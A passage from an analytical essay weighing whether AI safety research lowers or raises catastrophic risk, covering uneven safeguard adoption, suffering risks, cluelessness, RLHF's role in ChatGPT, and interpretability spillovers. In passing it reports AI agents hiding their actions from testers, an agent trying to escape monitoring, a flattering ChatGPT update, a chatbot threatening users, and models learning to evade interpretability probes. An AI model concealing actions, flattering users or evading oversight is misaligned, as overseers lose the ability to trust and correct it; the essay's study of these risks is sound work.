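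Safety work seems to produce warnings as well as prevent them. The president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explained to senators what OpenAI's agents had done and how they had tried to hide it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event alarms only people who have already worked out what it would mean, so most of the work of making it a warning happens beforehand. Some warnings also don't come from accidents, so preventing accidents wouldn't remove them. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that a bipartisan Senate bill came about largely because a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

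### Uneven adoption

An argument from 2026 starts from the fact that safeguards are usually voluntary. If researchers show that a costly new safeguard is necessary, careful companies will adopt it and careless ones won't. The careful companies slow down, the careless ones pull ahead, and the most powerful AI ends up in the worst hands. The premises are:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
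2. Careful companies, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, advance more slowly than careless ones.
3. Careless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong policy work and advocacy, careful companies will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers propose than careless companies will.

Under the first premise, a small lead grows into a large one, because better models attract more investment and help their makers build the next models. The author considers the second premise perhaps the weakest but still leans towards it, because tests use computing power, failed tests cause delays, and careful companies may turn down profitable contracts, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US defence department. The third premise is hard to dispute. The author thinks the fourth is probably true, and says the argument's strength depends on how true it is.

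Safety research could do net harm if it slowed a careful company enough to let a careless one take the lead. Suppose the two companies are equally likely to lead, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one leads and 20% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 15%. A new safeguard that halves the careful company's risk to 5% lowers the overall risk to 12.5% if nothing else changes. But if the safeguard slows the careful company so much that its chance of leading drops below one third, the overall risk rises above 15%.

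That would be a very big drop for one safeguard, though perhaps not for twenty. There is little sign of it so far. The author admits that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite large differences in safety, and expects a gap to open later, once AI does more of the work of improving AI. The argument also assumes that safeguards only hold a company back. Much research tries to make them less burdensome, and a safeguard that slows companies down very little is easier to persuade careless ones to adopt. If a safeguard makes the product more reliable, careless companies may adopt it for commercial reasons, although it may then speed up capabilities as well.

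Even if every premise is true, the remedy is more safety work of another kind. The author wants more money for lobbying, advocacy and policy, ideally without cutting research budgets, so that governments impose the same safeguards on everyone. A modest example is a rule requiring every leading developer to hire outside auditors. Research and regulation complement each other, because officials can't require a test that nobody has invented. The argument is therefore a reason to worry if the field produces safeguards much faster than governments adopt them, and a reason for donors who already fund a lot of technical research to put their next dollar into policy.

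### Near misses

The last argument, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne touch on in a footnote, concerns outcomes worse than extinction. A climber's fall can't get any worse once she is high enough to die, and a similar limit on the harm from AI would seem to limit how far the second premise of their argument applies. They doubt that AI has such a limit, because it could enslave and torture people instead of killing them.

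In the forum discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) develops the worry that safety research could increase s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, by producing AI systems whose goals are close to human values but still wrong. An AI system with a goal unrelated to people might wipe out humanity and fill the universe with something lifeless, such as paperclips, which would be terrible but might involve no suffering. A system that had learned human values imperfectly would have a concept of suffering and an interest in creating conscious beings, and might create vast numbers of them in bad conditions. In the worst case, a programmer's sign error could make a system maximise suffering instead of minimising it.

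Another participant, who posts as steve2152 and disclosed a conflict of interest, replied with an analogy to darts. The bullseye is a good future, other parts of the board are terrible ones, and missing the board scores zero. Better aim is dangerous only for someone who would otherwise miss the board. But steve2152 argued that every developer wants AI to do roughly what its users ask, and that obvious techniques will achieve this even if nobody works on safety. If the darts are going to hit the board anyway, better aim mostly moves them towards the bullseye.

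This is a good reply, but it depends on how AI develops, and steve2152 said that other kinds of system might well end up with random goals. MichaelStJules was unconvinced for a different reason, which is that an AI system might become more interested in creating conscious beings at every step from a random goal to a perfect one. In that case, bringing a system's goals closer to perfect could raise the risk even if they would never have been random.

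A separate reply is that conflict between people and AI is more likely to end in extinction than in lasting misery. Cappelen and colleagues argue that if competition for resources led AI systems to push people down to bare subsistence, the systems would probably push them below it too. This makes misery among surviving humans less likely, but it has little bearing on new minds that an AI system might create for its own purposes.

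The argument also depends on how much worse a future of astronomical suffering would be than extinction. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of astronomical suffering by 0.001 points, though neither figure is based on measurement. The programme does net harm only if that suffering would be more than 100 times as bad as extinction. People who give special moral weight to preventing suffering may well accept such a ratio, but many others won't.

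The worry is most serious for attempts to give AI a full picture of human values, which steve2152 agreed carry extra dangers from sign errors and from threats by other AI systems. It barely applies to research on keeping AI to narrow tasks. Some safety work directly reduces the danger of a near miss, for example working out in advance what happens if someone gets a sign wrong, as a programmer once did with the early language model GPT-2.

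## The case that the net effect cannot be known

Those who defend safety work as a cheap hedge believe that it lowers the risk of catastrophe on balance, while critics such as Cappelen and colleagues argue that much of it raises that risk. A third view is that nobody can tell which effect is larger. Funding safety work brings a small chance of vast harm, and so does refusing to fund it. If nobody knows which chance is larger, advice to be careful doesn't favour either choice.

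### Danger on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) raised this problem for health and environmental law in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The weaker form of the precautionary principle, which governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. The stronger form, which environmentalists supported at the 1998 Wingspread meeting in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a potentially harmful activity. Sunstein rejects the stronger form because it "leads in no direction at all". If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe, some patients avoid side effects, but others die without the drug. The rule therefore forbids both approval and delay, since either could cause harm.

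AI safety has many such cases. An AI company can't prove that its next model is safe, so under the strong principle it must not build the model. But a researcher also can't prove that publishing a new training method won't help the company build the model sooner, and a government can't prove that a national halt won't give a more reckless country the lead. Doing nothing fails the same test, because companies would carry on building AI without the safeguards.

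Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. The payoff table for the cheap hedge, for example, includes the harm AI might do but omits any harm from safety work. A critic who treats doing no safety work as the safe option likewise overlooks the harm that safety work might prevent. Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that ignores probabilities, but someone who estimates both risks may still find that one is larger.

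Philosophers call the equivalent problem for Pascal's wager the many-gods objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* recounts Denis Diderot's reply to Pascal that an imam could reason the same way. If the Christian God punishes Muslims and Allah punishes Christians, each faith offers an infinite reward and risks an infinite punishment. A more awkward possibility for the wager is the "Professor's God", who rewards honest sceptics and punishes people who believe out of self-interest, including those who believe because of the wager.

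The counterpart in AI is a catastrophe caused by an attempt to prevent one, for instance by making a dangerous system just reliable enough for a company to release. But because the stakes in the cheap-hedge argument are finite, a small chance of backfiring doesn't automatically cancel a larger chance of success. The many-gods objection is a serious problem only if the two chances are similar, or if nobody can estimate them well enough to compare them.

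### The exchange between Matthews and Carey

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, had no faith that anyone understood AI risk well enough to tell how much a charity was reducing it. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he described the worries he took away from a conference of effective altruists that summer. People there had told him that even a minute reduction in AI risk outweighs the relief of poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes his arithmetic, in which a donation that cuts the odds of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ saves an expected 10³⁵ lives, but one that cuts them by 10⁻⁶⁵ saves an expected ten-trillionth of a life.

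He was also unsure whether working on the problem would raise or lower the risk. The obvious way to work on it, he wrote, was to do more AI research, which "might increase the likelihood of the very apocalypse this camp frets over".

Ryan Carey (2015) answered both points in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. He thought the tiny numbers were a distraction, since nothing Matthews had said about AI implied that the chance of doing useful safety research was even as low as one in a hundred. He also quoted a comparison with elections: a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, yet nobody rejects campaigning on principle because the chance is so small.

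On the second point, Carey replied that safety advocates were also lobbying politicians and forecasting the technology, and that the purpose of their research was differential progress. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, wanted more research on inferring people's goals from their behaviour and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Carey thought it would be odd if all these approaches raised the risk.

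Carey was right about the tiny numbers, because the case for safety work doesn't need them. His answer about direction is weaker. A donor has to pick one approach, and that approach could backfire even if it would be odd for all of them to. Carey also advised people who are unsure about a claim to move their guess closer to 50%. That seems fair for a claim such as "human-level AI is possible". But if someone gives a project a 50% chance of lowering the risk and a 50% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero.

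Matthews (2026) has since written, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, that it is extremely obvious he was wrong to dismiss AI. He admires what people he met at the conference went on to do. They include Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of the inner mechanisms of neural networks and then co-founded Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. Matthews is hardly a neutral judge, because he now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood.

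Matthews's retraction settles that AI was going to matter, but not whether the effect was good or bad. Anthropic does a great deal of safety research and also builds some of the most capable models in the world, so one could see its founding as the best or the worst thing to come out of that conference. In a response to Matthews, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj suggested it may have been the worst.

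### The chance that one's own work makes a difference

Like Bengio, *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the danger is too likely for the comparison with Pascal's wager to hold. It reports that people who work in AI safety put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or 50%. A reader who works in the field agreed with most of this but pointed out that one person's influence on the risk may still be vanishingly small.

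In a thought experiment from 2026, a coin toss at the end of time will send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should keep the wallet because the stranger almost certainly can't fix the toss. Your decision should depend on the chance that handing over the wallet changes the outcome. Similarly, a donor to AI safety needs to know the chance that the donation averts a catastrophe, and can't work that out from a high estimate of the danger alone. The thought experiment's inventor is optimistic about that chance, on the grounds that few people make the big decisions about AI and almost anyone can reach somebody who can reach them.

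People can reasonably act on a small chance when they have records to estimate it from. Airlines have counted jet engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flight hours, and pilots sensibly rehearse for them. Campaigners can calculate their odds from past vote totals. Nobody has comparable records for safety research.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and would be 22% without the field's 1,100 full-time workers. Divided equally, that reduction is about 0.002 percentage points per worker. Estimates of the total risk differ by tens of percentage points, so nobody could find one worker's effect by estimating the risk with and without them. They could only guess at the steps by which a project might help or harm.

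Say that a project has a 1% chance of producing a useful method, that a company then has a 10% chance of adopting it, and that the method then has a 0.1% chance of averting a catastrophe. Together these make one chance in a million. Say also that the project has a 1% chance of speeding up capabilities, and that the lost time then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. That is one in a million as well. Now allow each guess to be wrong by a factor of five in either direction:

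| Chances in a million | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project averts a catastrophe (three guesses) | 0.008 | 1 | 125 |
| The project causes a catastrophe (two guesses) | 0.04 | 1 | 25 |

The project might lower the risk by as much as 125 in a million or raise it by as much as 25 in a million. The overall risk is about 20% in either case, and knowing that figure more exactly would not help determine whether the project raises or lowers it.

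Supporters tend to leave out the second row. One reader of the coin-toss story objected that the stranger can only help or do nothing, whereas people in AI safety can also do harm. The reader said that most people in the field believe some respected projects are making catastrophe more likely, but disagree about which ones.

### Crucial considerations

Better guesses would narrow the ranges in the table, but a new fact or argument can also reverse a conclusion. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) calls these crucial considerations. He imagines a hiker who is adjusting course by compass and working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the careful adjustments were worthless.

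Several crucial considerations can follow one another, each reversing the last. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine and provide clean energy.
2. Don't, because someone could use it to make terrible weapons.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway, and it had better be responsible people.
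4. Don't, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only bring the danger sooner.
5. Fund it, because nobody will prepare for the danger until a large project begins, and a project that begins early will take longer and leave more time to prepare.
6. Don't, because superintelligent AI could protect people from nanotechnology but not the other way round, so AI should come first.
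7. Don't oppose it either, because that would alienate scientists whose cooperation is worth more than a slight delay.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the sequence ended there. Most of the steps are familiar from debates about AI. The third is the usual defence of a safety-minded company that builds powerful models, and the fourth is the usual reply.

He extended the doubt even to a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The list's main effect on the world might be to bring advanced AI slightly closer, so the secretary may have done harm. But doubt this broad is not a special objection to safety work, because it applies equally to whatever a donor or researcher would do instead.

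Bostrom still looked for a direction. He proposed what he called signposts, aims concrete enough that people can see whether a project advances them and good enough that people can be fairly sure they want more of them. His tentative list included faster progress on controlling AI and slower progress on computer hardware. He was unsure about preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes, because surviving one might lead people to adopt better safeguards. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne worry about lost warnings for the same reason.

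Signposts help less when a project advances one and works against another. Bostrom wanted better control of AI and wanted AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would. A control method that makes AI more profitable serves the first aim but works against the second.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains when unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes who meets whom that day, and therefore which children people conceive, and one of those children might have a murderous dictator among their descendants. The actual total of these distant effects tends to drift further from zero as they accumulate, like the position of someone who takes random steps left and right. But for every story in which helping produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible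 one in which walking past does. The effects therefore cancel in expectation and give no reason to do one thing rather than the other, so helping is still right. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

Complex cluelessness, by contrast, arises when there are real reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, real reasons to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, and evaluators can estimate how many. But saving them also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Outside funding of health services might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. Such effects could be larger than the direct benefit, and nobody can assume that they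 cancel out, because the arguments on each side are not symmetrical.

Safety work fits this description well. A tool that monitors AI agents may catch one trying to escape, but it may also reassure a company enough to release agents it would otherwise have held back. There are specific reasons to expect each effect. Withholding the tool doesn't reassure the company in the same way, so this case lacks the symmetry in the example of helping the old lady. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that even Greaves's distinction fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

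Greaves tentatively explores the idea that a reasonable person in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the project in the table, some of these probabilities would imply that it does good and others that it does harm. She admits that a sceptic may be right that each person should simply settle on one probability, in which case the difficulty disappears.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks the difficulty is deeper because people haven't thought of many of the relevant futures, a problem he calls unawareness. Someone who had never heard that advanced AI might be hard to control could sensibly want to speed up its development so that it could help with other dangers. Today's donors may be missing something just as important. They have also thought of some possibilities only in outline,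 such as a race between countries that ends in a war with new weapons, and can't say much about how likely or how bad those are.

DiGiovanni's argument, as *Cluelessness* (2026) summarises it, has three premises. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, a person must be able to say that a better-informed and more capable version of themselves would expect the preferred action to have better consequences overall. They can't say this if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Their understanding is too coarse when the consequences include the whole future. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone gives no reason to prefer working on AI safety to not working on it.

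DiGiovanni also argues that people cannot assume the consequences they haven't thought of cancel out. Each newly discovered consequence is evidence about the others, but it is unclear whether it suggests that their net effect is good or bad.

The argument concerns only the good of everyone, everywhere, for all time, so it doesn't rule out acting for ordinary reasons such as honesty and compassion. It also doesn't support critics of safety work, because someone who can't tell whether a project helps also can't tell whether stopping it would help.

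### Acting on a best guess

One reader of DiGiovanni's summary argued that cluelessness shouldn't change what anyone does. If people are clueless, no other action is better than the one they already preferred, and if they aren't, the preferred action is the best one. Like the cheap-hedge argument, this assumes that nothing is at stake in one of the two cases, here the one where people are clueless. But a donor with other reasons to act can lose something in that case. Someone who gives to AI safety only because the expected benefits are so vast, and would otherwise give to poor families nearby, gives up the chance to help those families.

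Others say a rational person has to settle on a single number, because someone who refuses to rank the options might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off by their own standards. DiGiovanni replies that this risk doesn't show which option has better consequences, so it can't justify choosing any particular number.

The project in the table shows why the choice of number matters. Suppose each guess is equally likely to be five times too high, about right, or five times too low. On average across these possibilities, the project has 8.8 chances in a million of averting a catastrophe and 4.3 of causing one. With $3.4 quadrillion at stake, the expected net benefit is about $15 billion. Now suppose a second analyst has the same middle estimates, including one chance in a million of causing a catastrophe, but thinks the harm depends on four uncertain steps instead of two, each with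 the same margin of error. The average chance of causing a catastrophe rises to 18.2 in a million, and the project does an expected $32 billion of net harm.

A best guess can still be better than chance, and Matthews offers some evidence that careful speculation about AI can be accurate. He notes that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, both from the AI safety community, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, and that a 2024 report forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when actual investment was on track for $650–700 billion. This is a good reason to trust these forecasters on AI progress, but it is harder to forecast how a grant will affect the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can check that forecast a year later.

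### Clearer projects and better information

A more practical reply is that some projects are much less uncertain than others. One objection to DiGiovanni is that people make sensible decisions every day without a full model of the consequences. He answers that a person is clueless only when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He thinks comparisons based on the good of the whole universe clearly meet that condition. A donor with a more modest aim, such as preventing a catastrophe in the next ten years, may be clueless about some projects but not others.

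In the table, the project could do net good or net harm because the ranges for its benefit and harm overlap. If its worst plausible harm were 0.005 in a million, it would do net good even on the lowest estimate of its benefit. A project that fixes a known fault in a system a company has already released might come close to that figure, since the fix has little effect on what the company builds next. A general method for making models follow instructions is much further from it, because every developer wants one. In 2015, Carey similarly called strategy and political work more "unambiguously good" than technical research, although campaigns can also provoke opposition.

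When it is unclear whether a project would raise or lower the risk, donors can also pay for a study to find out. Suppose a project is equally likely to lower the risk by 10 in a million or to raise it by 10 in a million. Without more information, funding it would not change the risk on average. If a study could reveal which effect the project would have, the donor would fund it only if it lowered the risk, for an average reduction of 5 in a million. A study that is right only 60% of the time would still yield an average reduction of 1 in a million, which is worth $3.4 billion if $3.4 quadrillion is at stake.

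Bostrom recommended more analysis of this kind and advised against hasty, irreversible steps. He also warned against overreacting to each new argument, since another may soon reverse it. Waiting has a downside, however, because AI companies keep working while donors investigate, and researchers can't look for a consequence that nobody has thought of. But they can find out how soon a safety method appears in commercial products, and whether companies release riskier systems once they have it.

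## Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the safety method that is easiest to trace into commercial products. It began as research on training AI systems using people's judgments of their behaviour, and five years later OpenAI used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. People who worry about capability spillover usually start with this case.

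### How RLHF went from a safety project to ChatGPT

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The result can continue almost any text but is poor at following instructions. Given a question, it may produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF changes this in four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
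2. The model produces several answers to each of many new requests, and people mark which ones they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences by giving every answer a score.
4. The first model practises on further requests, and an algorithm adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

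1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of three points means 95%. In the last step, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, because otherwise it tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Safety researchers liked the method because people can often judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected the basic version to fail eventually, since people misjudge things and a clever system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But he thought those failures would be hard to fix until someone had built the basic version. In 2017, most researchers considered it impractical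 to use expensive human judgements.

Christiano began working on RLHF full time at OpenAI that year. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him to use real human judgements instead of simulated ones. In the first experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. An attempt with language models in 2017 went badly because the models were too weak, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving had a working version by 2019. Christiano's team then improved it until it seemed ready for products. By early 2022, OpenAI had InstructGPT, and people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed that November. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest growth they could recall for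 a consumer internet app.

### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

Christiano defended the work in early 2023, arguing that RLHF didn't yet matter much to AI companies' revenue, because training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed it once it did matter. He expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to speeding up the field to be small, because they are a small part of it and aren't trying to speed it up. It seemed unwise to him in any case to hold back a method that makes AI do what people want, like keeping the tax system painful so that voters will oppose new taxes.

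Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this hard to reconcile with the recent effects of ChatGPT. He thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of that to RLHF, the only substantial difference he could see between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

The sum looked absurd to Christiano until Habryka explained that he was counting $200–500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including most of what large technology companies spent on AI internally. Another participant thought that total was far too high. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%, and he and Habryka then compared estimates in weeks. Habryka's estimate is longer because he thinks the money ChatGPT attracted went to companies trying to build very powerful AI. He guesses that money spent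 there speeds up AI development three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of this due to RLHF | Very little | At least half |
| RLHF brought powerful AI forward by | Days at most | At least 4–8 weeks |

Christiano later guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called them wild guesses, and they cover only his work, so the total for everyone who developed RLHF could be several times larger.

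Most of the remaining gap comes from the second row, which covers what RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning. Christiano pointed to two versions of GPT-3.5, one OpenAI trained only on good examples and one it trained with RLHF. In comparisons he had seen, the RLHF version was modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

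Habryka answered that earlier chatbots had failed because they said outrageous things, and that RLHF gives developers much finer control over this. Soon afterward, in February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened users. A well-informed observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the next-best method, supervised training, produced something no company could sell. Others thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

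The Bing case doesn't settle the matter, but both men could be partly right. Another participant suggested that RLHF may improve a model's average answer only a little but its worst answers a lot. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, so RLHF could still have made the product possible.

They also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF, and when. Habryka noted that when ChatGPT came out, the only other company with its own version was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano replied that the team behind ChatGPT, under John Schulman, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if warned that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.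 Christiano doubted this. A delay of a few months seems plausible, but a delay of several years does not, given how much money was at stake once language models worked.

Christiano conceded two points that weaken his case more than the Bing chatbot does. First, most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the basic method. Second, he thought a better argument against his colleagues was that people who cared about safety had helped train large language models in the first place. They knew when they built GPT-3 that it would advance capabilities, so this was a deliberate choice rather than a spillover.

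### Do small accelerations add up?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that people too easily excuse work on capabilities by saying that someone else would soon have done it. Useful ideas can remain little known for years, and the essay gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to reason step by step before it answers. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and companies then began training models to use it. The essay also claims that progress is roughly exponential, so a small acceleration today has large effects later.

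A commenter who works on alignment showed that the second claim is mistaken. Suppose capabilities grow as *C*₀ · exp(*kt*), and an idea raises them at once by a fraction *g*. The new curve is

(1 + *g*) · *C*₀ · exp(*kt*) = *C*₀ · exp(*k*(*t* + *s*)), where *s* = ln(1 + *g*) / *k*.

The idea moves the whole curve earlier by *s*, and this lead never grows. If capabilities double every year, an idea that raises them by 1% brings each later milestone forward by about five days, whether the milestone is two years away or twenty. The lead is also constant in any process where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. The idea saves only the time that everyone else would have needed to make the same advance.

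By contrast, if powerful AI is ten years away, an idea that permanently raises the rate of progress by 1% makes it arrive 36 days sooner. ChatGPT may have had this kind of effect, because it drew money, researchers and large companies into AI, and most of them stayed. Habryka was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks lost, because a crowded field is harder to regulate.

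Christiano also thinks the harm is small because faster progress now partly slows progress later. If people avoid a method like RLHF, models build up unused abilities, known as an overhang, and progress jumps when someone adopts the method. Chips, trained staff and investment also take time to build up, however good AI looks. He suggests that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. Safety researchers would then lose a year with weaker systems but gain half a year with stronger ones. If time just before powerful AI arrives is twice as useful for safety, because researchers can then study systems that are nearly dangerous, the gain cancels the loss.

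There is little evidence for this effect. A preliminary analysis of past technologies found that large advances didn't slow later progress, although the person reporting it warned that the dataset was small and the statistics rough. The essay's objection is that nobody can use up an overhang without also advancing capabilities. Christiano himself thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, so in his view the later slowdown reduces the harm from spillover but doesn't eliminate it.

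Reinforcement learning has become far more important since that debate. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

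Reasoning models learn mainly from rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, rather than from RLHF. But companies that already had the staff and software to run reinforcement learning on language models had a head start, and they had assembled some of that staff and software for RLHF. If this head start, which neither Christiano nor Habryka counted, was even a month long, it outweighs everything in Christiano's column of the table.

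### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

Interpretability research could speed up capabilities, because engineers who understand a machine can usually build a better one. It looks less likely to do so than safety research that tries to improve models, because it aims to explain them.

The most often cited example is H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language model design from December 2022. Earlier that year, Anthropic researchers had described induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a novel has mentioned Mrs Dalloway, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears.

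Most language models use attention, which compares every word in a text with every other word, so the computing work grows with the square of the text's length. H3 replaces most of the attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text, and its work grows roughly as *n* log *n* for a text of *n* words. When a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, attention needs 10,000 times as much work and the state space model about 170 times as much. Earlier state space models were bad at recalling particular words, and H3's designers used the research on induction heads to work out what was missing.

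In 2023, several interpretability researchers were reassured that no state-of-the-art model used H3 or anything like it. Mamba, a better-known design from the end of that year, builds on H3 and shares an author with it, and Nvidia has since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Among frontier models, Claude may use a similar design. Epoch AI measured how long GPT and Claude models take to begin answering as prompts get longer. Claude's time grew almost in proportion to prompt length, which suggests that it relies much less on full attention than GPT does. But there are several ways to avoid full attention, such as restricting attention to nearby earlier words, and many of them are unrelated to H3.

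Even for H3, interpretability deserves only part of the credit. The model's designers were already working on state space models, and they might have solved the recall problem by trial and error. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists more cases. In 2013, two researchers found a better image classifier by examining what a network responds to. Later work on how models keep track of word order helped make very long prompts possible. Potts, who wants more people to take the field seriously, counts any careful analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. Every AI company does some analysis of this kind for its own reasons, so much of his list is not spillover from safety work.

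Potts says interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly in 2025, OpenAI found and fixed the fault by studying the model's behaviour and changing its training. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. So interpretability may have done little harm so far, but its benefit may also have been small, and the net effect depends on both.

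Some critics expect the balance between safety and capabilities to get worse. They argue that any insight into how models work can serve either purpose, and that most will be used to improve capabilities because that work is easier and employs more people. One reply is that if companies already have many easy ways to improve a model, another would add little, while a first reliable way to detect deception would matter a great deal.

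### Interpretability as a business

The company Goodfire now sells interpretability partly as a way to train better models. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, and predicted that the field would improve training and efficiency as well as safety. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes how this might work. At present, developers train a model, test it, change the data and try again. Goodfire wants to see what the model learns from each example and choose what it retains.

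For example, a model trained on many texts that solve simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. With interpretability tools, developers can split the update from each text into labelled parts, such as arithmetic and pirate speech, and keep only the arithmetic. Simply blocking the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, but Goodfire reports that subtler methods have worked in its experiments so far.

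Goodfire expects the same technique to improve alignment and to help models learn faster from less data. If it's right, it will be hard to fund the first without also funding the second. The company says it isn't trying to build general superintelligence or AI that improves itself, but a competitor could use a published method to build either.

The first demonstration, in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026), concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. Goodfire's researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model was probably making something up. They then used the probe's output as the reward in reinforcement learning, so they did not have to pay for an outside judge to check every claim. The model hallucinated less, without side effects on its other behaviour, and the probe could still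 detect the remaining hallucinations.

That improves honesty and also has commercial value, since companies hesitate to rely on a system that invents facts. But it also carries a safety risk. If developers train models against their interpretability tools, the models may learn to avoid detection by those tools, which would then be useless as an independent check. Goodfire proposes using one set of tools for training and another for evaluation, but says that this needs extensive testing before anyone tries it on a frontier model. The firm now uses interpretability to improve training on a small scale, and the leading companies could adopt its methods if they prove cheap enough.

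### What benchmarks can show

A gain in safety counts for less if AI companies would have made it anyway by building more capable models. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues examined how often this is true of gains on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

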